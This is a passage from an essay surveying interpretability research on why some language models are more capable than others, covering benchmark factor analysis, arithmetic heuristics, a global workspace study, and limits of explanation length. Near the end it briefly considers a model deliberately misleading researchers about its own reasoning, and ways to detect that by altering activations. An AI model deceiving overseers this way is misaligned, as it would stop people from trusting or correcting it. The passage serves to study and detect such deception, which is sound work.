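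A factor that correlates with model size might still be a real ability, since larger models could have more of it. Size also explains only part of the correlation between tests, which fell from an average of 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from every score. Differences in training may explain some of the remaining correlation, because two models with the same number of parameters may have learned from very different amounts of text.

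Kearns also tested whether the three capabilities predict scores on a new test better than rival methods do, by holding back each test in turn and predicting the best models' scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16 with the three capabilities, 1.47 with an older method that extracts one dominant component, and 3.56 with size alone. Chance could easily explain the difference between the first two methods. Both did much better than size alone, so a model's scores on other tests add a lot of information beyond its size.

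### Facts, grammar and reading

Another way to look for separate abilities is to see whether they grow at different rates. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested 23 open-weight models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. It measured linguistic competence with tests of vocabulary, grammar and sentence meaning, and it measured stored knowledge with questions the models had to answer from memory.

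Stored knowledge scores rose about twice as steeply with model size as language scores did. A model with ten times as many parameters typically scored about 0.14 higher on knowledge and 0.07 higher on language, on a scale from 0 to 1. Size accounted for 81% of the variation in knowledge scores but only about half of the variation in language scores.

The two slopes are not quite comparable because the language scores had less room to rise. Most of the language tests offer two options, so guessing gets about half of them right, while guessing at trivia gets almost nothing right. The smallest model already scored 0.57 on the language tests.

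Models of equal size provide better evidence. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest language score of all 23 models, 0.77, but scored only 0.43 on stored knowledge. OLMo-2-32B scored 0.71 on language and 0.58 on knowledge. Gemma 2 9B, which is less than a third of their size, beat both at answering questions about a supplied passage. If a single general ability determined these scores, the three models would rank in the same order on every measure. Collado-Montañez and colleagues suggest building small models that are good at language and letting them look facts up elsewhere.

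### Why a factor is not a mechanism

Even if one factor accounted for all the shared variation in scores, that would not show that models have a general mechanism. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills and every model learns them in the same order, most useful first, as the quantization theory of scaling proposes. One test requires the odd-numbered skills and another the even-numbered ones. A model with the first 200 skills scores 20% on both tests, and one with the first 600 scores 60% on both. Because the scores correlate perfectly, factor analysis would find one general ability, even though the tests have no skills in common.

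Conversely, every model in a sample might rely on the same mechanism for every task. If it worked equally well in all of them, it would cause no differences in their scores, so factor analysis would not detect it.

Several sets of factors can also explain the same scores. Suppose a model's mathematics score is *g* + *d* and its language score is *g* − *d*. One could call *g* general ability and *d* a leaning towards mathematics, or say that mathematics and language are separate but correlated abilities. Both descriptions fit the scores exactly, so no analysis of those scores could show which is right.

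Kearns says the thesis provides no rigorous basis for claiming that the capabilities cause the scores, and suggests that researchers look for the circuits behind the capabilities and intervene on those circuits. A mechanism would then be general if removing it hurt performance on many different tasks and improving it helped performance on them.

### Several routes to one sum

Models often use several procedures at once to add, even though addition seems like a single skill. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a one-layer model trained only to add handled the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different digit positions.

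Language models that learned from ordinary text use less tidy procedures. According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), they solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb. One neuron in a late layer favours the answers "5", "05" and "005", and the study classifies it as a detector of results between 4 and 6. But the neuron also favours 948 and 891, which don't fit that description. Each rule is unreliable alone, but several together can narrow the options to one answer. For 47 + 58, one rule might favour answers between 100 and 110 and another answers ending in 5, and only 105 satisfies both.

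*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with two parallel paths for addition. For a sum such as 36 + 59, one path estimates how large the answer is, while the other works out that it must end in 5. The model combines the two to get 95. The paper used a method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's MLPs with a more interpretable component that approximates them, then traces how each step in this replacement model contributes to an answer. The traced paths belong to the replacement, so they show what the original model does only where the approximation is good.

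These findings and Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix may partly describe the same computation at different levels, although they seem to conflict because the helix looks like one elegant algorithm. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an "addition module" that represents numbers on several circles and solves a smaller problem on each. For 6 + 8, the circle that repeats every two numbers gives 0, the one that repeats every five gives 4, and the one that repeats every ten also gives 4. The module needs further circles to distinguish 14 from 4. A neuron that responds to one part of the ten-number circle would look like a rule of thumb for answers with a particular last digit.

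The number of mechanisms depends partly on where researchers draw the boundaries between them. Goodfire's module could count as one mechanism for addition or as a separate mechanism for each circle. Either way, it isn't a general ability, because all its parts do arithmetic. If other skills are built in the same way, an explanation of a model's intelligence would have to describe several parts for each skill.

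### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for machinery that many tasks share. It draws on global workspace theory, a theory of the brain in which specialised processes run in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. The Anthropic researchers asked whether anything in their company's Claude models plays a similar role.

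They began with information that a model is ready to put into words. At each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would change the model's final vector, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, *J*. Leaving out some rescaling, the matrix gives every token a score:

token scores = *WJh*

Here *h* is the vector of activations and *W* is the matrix that normally converts the final vector into scores for the next token. Averaging matters because a calculation on one prompt would mostly reflect what that prompt requires. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a matrix of such rates of change.

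The lens assigns every token a direction in the activations. Typically, about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that these directions describe.

In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

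The "spider" direction might already have contained the answer, 8, in which case the swap would have replaced the answer and not the animal. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate step or the answer at different depths in the model. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a gap of about 17% of the model's depth. The model was therefore using the animal before it had computed the number of legs.

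The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. For 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, they identified a pattern of activity for that step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The part inside made up about 10% to 15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the larger part outside did so in 28% of cases, which fell to 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

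In a workspace, the same representation must also serve many purposes. When researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the right answer for China each time. In a broader set of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement succeeded in 76 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Either the model handles small numbers mostly outside the workspace, as one might expect from the arithmetic studies, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

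### What a model can do without it

Much of what a model does bypasses the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage's language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

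The researchers then removed the ten most active directions at every position, across a range of layers, while sparing any word the model was about to produce. The effect on different tasks was very uneven. Even the heaviest version of this ablation hardly affected these tasks:

- answering multiple-choice exam questions from a test called MMLU
- picking the odd one out
- finding an answer in a passage
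- judging whether a review is positive
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Accuracy on multi-step questions fell to almost zero. Sonnet 4.5 also became much worse at analogies, simple ciphers, translation, summaries, trivia and sonnets, and on these tasks it scored well below the unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text held intermediate results that the workspace would otherwise have had to hold.

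The workspace is therefore general in one sense, since very different tasks depend on it. But it isn't the general factor from the test scores, because a model could lose most of it and still do well on MMLU, a widely used exam. It also isn't entirely clear why some tasks depend on the workspace more than others. Trivia questions and MMLU both draw on remembered facts, but only performance on trivia fell, perhaps because a model has to produce the answer to a trivia question and only has to recognise the right option in MMLU.

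Some of the model's attention heads appear to specialise in spreading the workspace's contents. Gurnee and colleagues picked out the 1% of heads that best copy J-space directions from one position to another. When they inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked it what it noticed, it named the concept 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time after they ablated these heads. Ablating the same number of random heads did not cause a similar drop. On ordinary text, ablating the copying heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

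The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, so it misses many that take several words to express. It shows almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the layers, perhaps because there is no workspace there or because the lens can't detect it. The researchers don't claim that Claude has the full structure that the theory ascribes to the brain. They found no clearly separate specialised processors, and information passes through the layers in one direction, whereas the brain's workspace depends on loops.

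Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discusses whether models have experiences. The study itself takes no position on this question. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

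### Do stronger models have better workspaces?

A larger or more reliable workspace could improve many abilities at once, which would make it a promising explanation for a capability gap. Gurnee and colleagues compared models mainly to check that their results held in more than one. On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swaps changed the answer as intended 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The eight-question difference between Haiku and the other two models could be due to chance, or the lens may fit Haiku less well.

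The researchers also compared models' control over the workspace by asking them to think about something, such as citrus fruit, while copying an unrelated sentence. Larger models tended to do this better, as measured by how often the target became the lens's top reading. This is a difference between weaker and stronger models, but the experiment doesn't connect it to their scores on anything else.

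The experiment that removed most of Sonnet 4.5's workspace seems to come closest to explaining why it is better than Haiku 4.5, but it doesn't pass the removal test. After the removal, Sonnet failed almost completely at multi-step questions and fell well below the level of Haiku, which has a workspace of its own. Researchers could instead measure workspace capacity in many models of the same size and see whether it predicts which ones do better on multi-step problems.

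Together with the arithmetic results, the study suggests that models have both specialised skills and shared machinery. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The workspace may carry each result to the next step while specialised parts do the adding and multiplying. If so, a weaker model could fail because it is bad at one of the steps or because it loses the result between them. Carrying results more reliably would help with more kinds of problem than multiplying better would.

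### Three kinds of understanding

Philosophers have long described understanding as seeing how things connect, and some now use interpretability research to ask whether models understand in this sense. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding, each depending on a different kind of internal organisation.

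Conceptual understanding, as Beckmann and Queloz describe it, connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. Their example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge's name, to descriptions of it in several languages and to pictures of it. They also require the feature to affect what the model does, not just to be active when the bridge is mentioned. Anthropic's researchers had shown that it does. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and the model was asked about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

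A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as "Michael Jordan is a basketball player," and keeps track of changes. A model with principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them, as the small network that learned modular addition did.

The tiers describe how a model handles a particular task, so a model can be at different tiers for different tasks. It can also use both a principle and a crude rule of thumb on the same task. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanisms handle a given task, rather than whether language models in general understand.

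A model that learns a principle needs fewer separate mechanisms, because one circuit can replace thousands of memorised answers. A stronger model might therefore have fewer mechanisms for a task than a weaker one, with each covering more cases. But the tiers classify mechanisms that researchers have already found, and they don't predict which model will reach which tier.

### Does it matter how a model gets its answers?

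Another view is that performance alone determines whether a system is intelligent, regardless of its internals. In Alan Turing's test, a machine counts as intelligent if the person talking to it can't tell whether it is a machine or a human. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft tested GPT-4's behaviour more broadly, using new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, many modelled on psychological tests. They treated the ability to combine ideas from different fields as a key sign of intelligence, and concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI.

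Grzankowski's first objection is that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model. When a child passes a reasoning test, we infer that the child is reasoning partly because we know that children's brains resemble those of adults. We don't have that knowledge about a language model, which has also been trained on a large part of the internet. He accepts that a machine could be intelligent in a way quite unlike ours, but thinks we would need different tests to show it.

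His second objection is that a system can imitate intelligence without having it. He uses John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a huge set of tables to answer Chinese messages perfectly, without understanding the answers. Grzankowski believes language models have made progress on flexibility and sensitivity to meaning, two things such a system lacks. He bases this on what researchers find inside the models, not on how well the models converse.

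A defender of the behavioural view could answer that nobody could build the tables. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible sequences of 100 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that can handle unrestricted conversation must therefore use a more compact method than pure lookup. This argument doesn't establish which method a model uses, and a large bag of heuristics is one possibility.

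Grzankowski's other example, the horse Clever Hans, fits both sides. Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. Investigators discovered this without looking inside the horse, by varying who was present and what those people knew. Hans succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer. This supports the view that performance is enough if the behavioural tests are good enough.

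But the investigators needed some idea of how Hans might be doing it before they could choose the right test. Knowing how a model works inside can suggest what to test. Gao and colleagues, for example, predicted from their bracket circuit that long lists would fool the model. Even someone who thinks only performance counts would still have reason to look inside a model, to find out where it will fail.

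## Would the explanation be too long for a person to understand?

People who look inside a large model may find far more than they can take in. Some researchers think this alone makes a full explanation impossible. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model's abilities depend on an enormous number of details.
2. An explanation that leaves out most of those details is false or incomplete.
3. An explanation that includes them is too long for a person to grasp.

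If all three are true, nobody can have a complete and accurate explanation of a large model. Someone might still be able to explain why one model is more capable than another, because that requires only an account of how the two differ.

### Three versions of the argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described how researchers working on chess, Go, speech recognition and vision tried to build their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but programs that relied on search, learning and a great deal of computation eventually outperformed theirs. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because they reflect the endlessly complex outside world. He wants developers to build in only general methods that let a system discover that complexity for itself.

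Sutton was advising people who build AI, not people who study it afterwards. But if he is right, only the learning method is short enough to write down. That method is part of how a model is made, and describing it leaves out what the model learned.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott use the argument against interpretability in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, over a billion times more than a person's short-term memory, which holds about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They doubt that anyone could describe a model's behaviour that briefly, and say that if it were possible, the model itself could probably be far simpler.

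They also argue that a summary loses the edge cases, the unusual inputs that no simple rule handles correctly. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem long ago. People can't fully explain their own decisions either; a driver often doesn't know why they chose one parking space over the one beside it.

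The third version is a reply to Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The commenter first supposes that full understanding means some person could answer any question about a model without handing the question to another system. The commenter argues that this is impossible because an AI inherits much of the detail of the real world, and no person can hold all of that detail.

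Perhaps the person could look up the details needed for each question instead. The commenter replies that the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer, which again requires knowing everything. Strong but inconclusive evidence might be enough in principle, but even that is hard to get in practice. Some components compensate when researchers switch others off, and some attention heads make an answer less likely while others make it more likely.

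### How many books?

A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 64 gigabytes, but not all of that is knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how much knowledge a model can hold by training language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They generated the facts at random, so they knew exactly how much information each one contained.

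Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study and 263 employers. A fact with *n* equally likely values contains log₂ *n* bits, so these five facts contain about 47 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li used how accurately a model had learned the biographies to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. After training on each fact 1,000 times, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter.

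At that rate, a model with 32 billion parameters stores 64 billion bits, or 8 gigabytes. If a book in plain text takes up 600 kilobytes, that is about 13,000 books. Reading them at one a week would take more than 250 years.

The true figure could be lower or higher. Models that saw each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter, and much less when most of the training text was useless filler. On the other hand, Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an estimate of 3.6 bits, which would give about 14 gigabytes. (This is Bojie Li, not Allen-Zhu's co-author Yuanzhi Li.)

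The knowledge would take up even more space if it were written out in sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At that density, 64 billion bits would fill over 90 billion words, or more than 900,000 books.

### Long knowledge, short machinery

These figures support the first premise, but they measure what a model knows, not how it uses that knowledge. If a model retrieves every country's capital in the same way, one description of that process covers them all, however many the model has stored.

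Li makes a similar distinction by dividing a model's parameters into three parts:

*N* = *N*(facts) + *N*(procedures) + *N*(language)

Li argues that better training can fit procedures, such as reasoning and following instructions, into fewer parameters, but can't do the same for facts. For example, nobody can use general knowledge to work out the year a particular club was founded. If about 500 different years are plausible, the model has to store about 9 bits to get the year right.

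To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. For some of the hardest, a model had to name the research field of a computer scientist whose work had been cited only 10 to 50 times, and give a paper or other detail to prove it. Among 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Among 100 models with known release dates, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which could easily be due to chance. If facts had become as compressible as Li believes skills have, scores would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

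Some of the link between size and score comes from how Li chose the questions. He dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, so larger models were likely to score higher. This filtering affects the comparison between older and newer models less. But newer models' training may have focused more on reasoning and less on obscure facts, which could hide an improvement in how efficiently they store facts.

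The evidence that a model's procedures are short is weaker. Li points out that a 7-billion-parameter model can now match the MMLU score of a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. But MMLU also tests remembered facts. The smaller model also still takes up 14 gigabytes, and making procedures ten times smaller would not make them short enough to read.

Small networks provide better evidence. A full table of answers for addition modulo 113 takes up about 11 kilobytes, while the formula that Nanda and colleagues found in their network fits on one line. The circuit that closes quotation marks in a sparse model has only 12 nodes. But language models use a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic, so a mechanism can also be a long list, even when the task has a short textbook method.

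A large model may also have thousands of circuits, so even short descriptions of them could add up to a long book. The explanation would be shorter if the same patterns kept recurring, since each would need explaining only once. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, describes many such patterns in image models. They have been harder to find in language models, which the series attributes to superposition.

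### What a short explanation can leave out

Leaving out details does not make an explanation false, and how complete it needs to be depends on what someone wants to know. This is an objection to the second premise, which is that any explanation that leaves out most of the details is a failure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) quotes another researcher's remark that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A researcher who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less exact explanation than one who has to guarantee that the model is safe.

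Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as faithful only if its intermediate steps closely match the activations at each layer of the model, so a summary that merely gives the right answers doesn't qualify. They also describe understanding as a kind of compression, in which someone finds regularities that let them reproduce or predict what they have seen. But compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document and doesn't help anyone understand it better.

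This distinction also weakens the argument that a short explanation would allow a much simpler model. It would do so only if the explanation could replace the model, and someone can explain how a model looks up birthdays without knowing any birthdays. If a model with 7 billion parameters really can match an older one with 70 billion, models have become simpler, but only by a factor of ten. Shrinking a model to the length of a paragraph would require a factor of a billion.

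The objection about edge cases is more serious for capability gaps. Suppose one model answers 95% of questions correctly and another answers the same 95% plus 4% more. An explanation that covers only ordinary questions could be accurate for both models without explaining the gap, which lies entirely in the unusual questions.

But unusual cases can have a simple cause. The one-layer arithmetic model that Quirke and colleagues started from made rare mistakes because it could not pass a carry through a column whose digits add up to nine. A gap is hard to explain briefly only if its edge cases have many unrelated causes. Hinton's pedestrians may be an example, since people in pictures can be partly hidden, badly lit or in costume, and each of these may require the model to do something different.

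### How long is the difference?

The difference between two models can take much less space to describe than either model. For example, rank-1 adjustments recovered most of a reasoning model's performance. But someone still has to work out what even a short list of numbers does before it counts as an explanation.

Venhoff and colleagues came closer to an explanation a person could read. In their steering experiments, they described the difference between a base model and a reasoning model as a few types of reasoning step. Steering recovered only part of the gap, and the rest may also have a short explanation that nobody has found, or it may consist of many small improvements.

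A complete account of a difference in knowledge can be very long. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters can store about 6 gigabytes more than one with 7 billion, or roughly 10,000 books, and a list of everything the larger one knows and the smaller one doesn't would be about that long. A much shorter account is that the larger model remembers rarer facts. Li's results suggest that this account can be used to predict the scores of new models fairly well. When he left each model out and estimated its size from its score, the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. By the four tests, the short account would help to predict a gap, but it doesn't locate the facts in the model or show how to add them to another.

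In another comment on Gao's essay, a mathematician raises a third possibility, that researchers might find a good explanation for each small set of inputs but none that covers them all. An explanation of how two models differ would then be a long list of differences, each specific to one small set of inputs, and a summary of the list might be too vague to predict anything.

Hidden structure elsewhere in the model is less of a problem for explaining a capability gap than it is for safety. A capability gap is a difference on a stated range of tasks, so structure that affects only other tasks can't make the explanation wrong. Someone trying to rule out a rare, dangerous behaviour can't limit the search to particular tasks. Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit can show how much of the gap the circuit explains, though it won't prove that researchers have missed nothing.

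### Explanatory optimism

Even a short explanation is useless to someone who can't understand the ideas in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of concepts that a model uses but people don't already have. People could learn the first kind with effort and a good explanation. The second kind, "alien concepts", also affects what the model does, but people could not understand these concepts no matter how anyone tried to translate them.

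The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts hardly matter. In its strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain kind, and in its weak version, most of it. Both versions allow people to take as much time as they need and to use notes, memory aids and other tools.

The idea comes from an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Similarly, a mind that can understand explanations up to a certain complexity might be able to understand any other mind of that complexity. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi have not defined this kind of complexity or argued that either version of the principle is true. They ask other researchers to state the principle precisely and then prove or refute it.

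They hold that interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak version is true. Researchers explain a model by saying what its activations represent and how it uses them. If most of the important activations represented alien concepts, researchers could still record which ones affected which, but they couldn't say what those activations meant.

The principle is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for explaining a capability gap. A person might understand why one model carries digits correctly and another doesn't, even if both models were full of alien concepts unrelated to addition. Conversely, people might understand most of a strong model but not the part that makes it better than the others. This seems especially likely if the model is better because it solves problems that no person has been able to solve.

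The principle also doesn't answer the argument about length. It allows unlimited time, so a model would count as understandable even if the explanation took 250 years to read.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn a machine's concepts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) cites work that used AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any person, to teach new chess concepts to grandmasters. It also describes a method that adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary for a concept with no exact human equivalent, such as the model's own idea of a good answer, so that people can discuss the concept with the model. These examples show that people can understand some unfamiliar concepts, but they come from cases where researchers found something they could teach.

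### Can AI systems do the explaining?

Human researchers are slow. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of the largest Chinchilla model, in which researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance. AI systems could work much faster, and one commenter on Gao's essay expects them to make complete explanations feasible.

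In an early attempt at OpenAI in 2023, GPT-4 described each neuron in GPT-2 XL, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Descriptions of just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and the vast majority scored poorly. Human descriptions were better than GPT-4's but still not good. The method worked less well on larger models.

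These figures are old. The average score rose when OpenAI used a more capable model to write the descriptions. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after checking them. Today's models would probably do much better, but Cammarata's 2026 audit of neurons relied on his own judgement and doesn't show by how much.

At 20 words each, descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would run to 6 million words, or about 60 books, and GPT-2 XL is tiny by today's standards. Even perfect descriptions would cover only when each neuron is active, not what it does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that responds to full stops might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might be used to count sentences.

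A description that fits one collection of text can also fail on another. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, in which the sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to follow a clear pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used different text.

Newer tools answer questions about a model instead of describing every part of it. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* discusses three of them: LatentQA, Activation Oracles and Predictive Concept Decoders. In each, researchers train a second model to read the activations of the model being studied and answer questions about them in ordinary language. This avoids the problem of length because a person reads only the answer to their question.

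It is hard to know whether the answer is true. A Predictive Concept Decoder makes its answers easier to trace by reducing the activations to 16 active concepts and predicting the first model's behaviour from those alone. Barez objects that a tool trained to predict accurately may still produce explanations that sound right but don't help anyone notice a mistake. He also argues that a flat list of 16 concepts leaves out how the concepts combine.

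Barez proposes an AI research agent that would turn a person's question into a hypothesis about the model, choose tools to test it, find the responsible components, and explain the result in terms the person knows. It could then edit the model and check for side effects. In his example, a doctor asks why a model has diagnosed iron deficiency. The agent reports that the model linked the patient's tiredness to a condition common at that age, and the doctor realises that this doesn't apply to the patient. This is a research plan, not a finished system.

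### Does the person who gets the answer understand?

Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which a model teaches people about itself. Over a long conversation, the model would work out what a person knows and finds confusing, and adapt its explanations to suit. They value the person's understanding for its own sake as well as for fixing the model.

A model may be a poor source of information about itself. Kim and colleagues point out that models generally don't know why they do well at some things and badly at others, much as native speakers struggle to explain the grammar of their language. Barez is more optimistic about models trained specifically to explain themselves, and cites evidence that they explain their own computations better than other models can. Both warn against simply trusting what a model says about its reasoning.

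A model might also mislead people deliberately. Kim and colleagues say their approach is probably the wrong tool in that case, because a conversation can easily miss important behaviour. They suggest that researchers could question a model while changing its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. If the model's account of a change didn't match what the researchers had done, they would know something was wrong.

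Kim and colleagues would test whether someone understands a model by asking them to predict what it will do in new cases. Suppose a person learns from talking with a model that it rates flowery answers higher. The person then sees pairs of answers that never came up in the conversation and guesses which one in each pair the model will rate higher. If they have understood, they should guess well.

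The result needs a comparison, though. If the model prefers the longer answer 80% of the time, someone who always picks the longer one will be right 80% of the time without learning anything about flowery language. Researchers could compare people who had the conversation with people who saw only a few of the model's ratings, and include many pairs of answers in which the shorter one is flowery.

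Such tests are expensive, and people vary a lot in what they already know, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people while a method is still being developed. This can show that an explanation contains useful information. But a language model may be able to use an explanation that is too long or too technical for a person, so only a test with people can show that people understand it.

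Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when the model is wrong. An explanation that leads someone to trust a wrong answer fails this test, however clear it seems. The test suits a doctor checking a diagnosis. To apply it to capability gaps, the expert would have to use the explanation to predict which questions each of two models will get wrong, before seeing their answers.

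Researchers can also test an AI-written explanation without understanding all of it. Suppose an AI system reports that 40 neurons make one model better than another at long addition. A researcher can ablate those neurons and see whether the advantage disappears, even if the report runs to thousands of pages. If it does disappear, the neurons matter. To show that they understand why, the researcher should be able to predict which sums the model will now get wrong and what wrong answers it will give.

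## Does understanding the parts amount to understanding the model?

Even if researchers had a correct description of every neuron in a large model, they might not know why the model is good at mathematics, because a description of each part can leave out how the parts work together. This concern is easier to test on a machine that people designed than on a language model, because nobody has a full explanation of a language model to compare the descriptions with.

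### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles. Another team had used microscope photographs of the chip to simulate its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. Jonas and Kording ran the opening of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on the simulated chip and recorded the state of every transistor throughout.

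In one experiment, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest made no difference.

No transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be misleading to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, which any program can use. The instructions for Donkey Kong aren't in the processor, since each game came on its own memory chip. A researcher could label every transistor with the games it affects and still not know what makes Donkey Kong run.

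Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of all the transistors together identified two real signals, the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

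Engineering students learn a much better explanation. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The instruction switches on some of the chip's modules, for example to add two numbers and store the result, and then the processor fetches the next instruction. This explanation hardly mentions transistors, and none of the methods produced it.

Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want, so they blame the methods. Each game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and they think they would have learned more by controlling exactly which instructions the chip ran. A better theory would have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. They also wanted methods that search for modules made of smaller modules.

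### Does the comparison hold for language models?

Researchers can read and change every value in a model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. But Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated chip, so access alone isn't enough to understand a system.

Models have other advantages over the chip. Researchers can write prompts that mostly test one ability, such as addition, which is close to the control that Jonas and Kording lacked. They can also insert activations from another prompt, rather than only disabling parts of the model. The chip ran games that were separate programs, but whatever a model has learned is in its weights. A neuron that matters for only one task may therefore really be specialised for that task.

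In other ways the chip was easier to study than a trained model. Its designers built it from modules, and researchers can look those modules up in a textbook. Nobody knows how far a trained model divides into modules, and researchers have no reference to check their findings against.

Removing parts of a model can produce the same confusion as removing transistors. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied circuits for various tasks in five models from three families. Circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and MLPs, consisted largely of the same MLPs whatever the task, much as all three games needed the same 1,560 transistors. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied too much between examples to describe the task in general.

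### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers usually speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour, as if there were only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had learned XOR, which means answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, including these two:

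(*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)

(*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

Both are right for every pair of inputs, but only the first has a step that detects when both inputs are 1.

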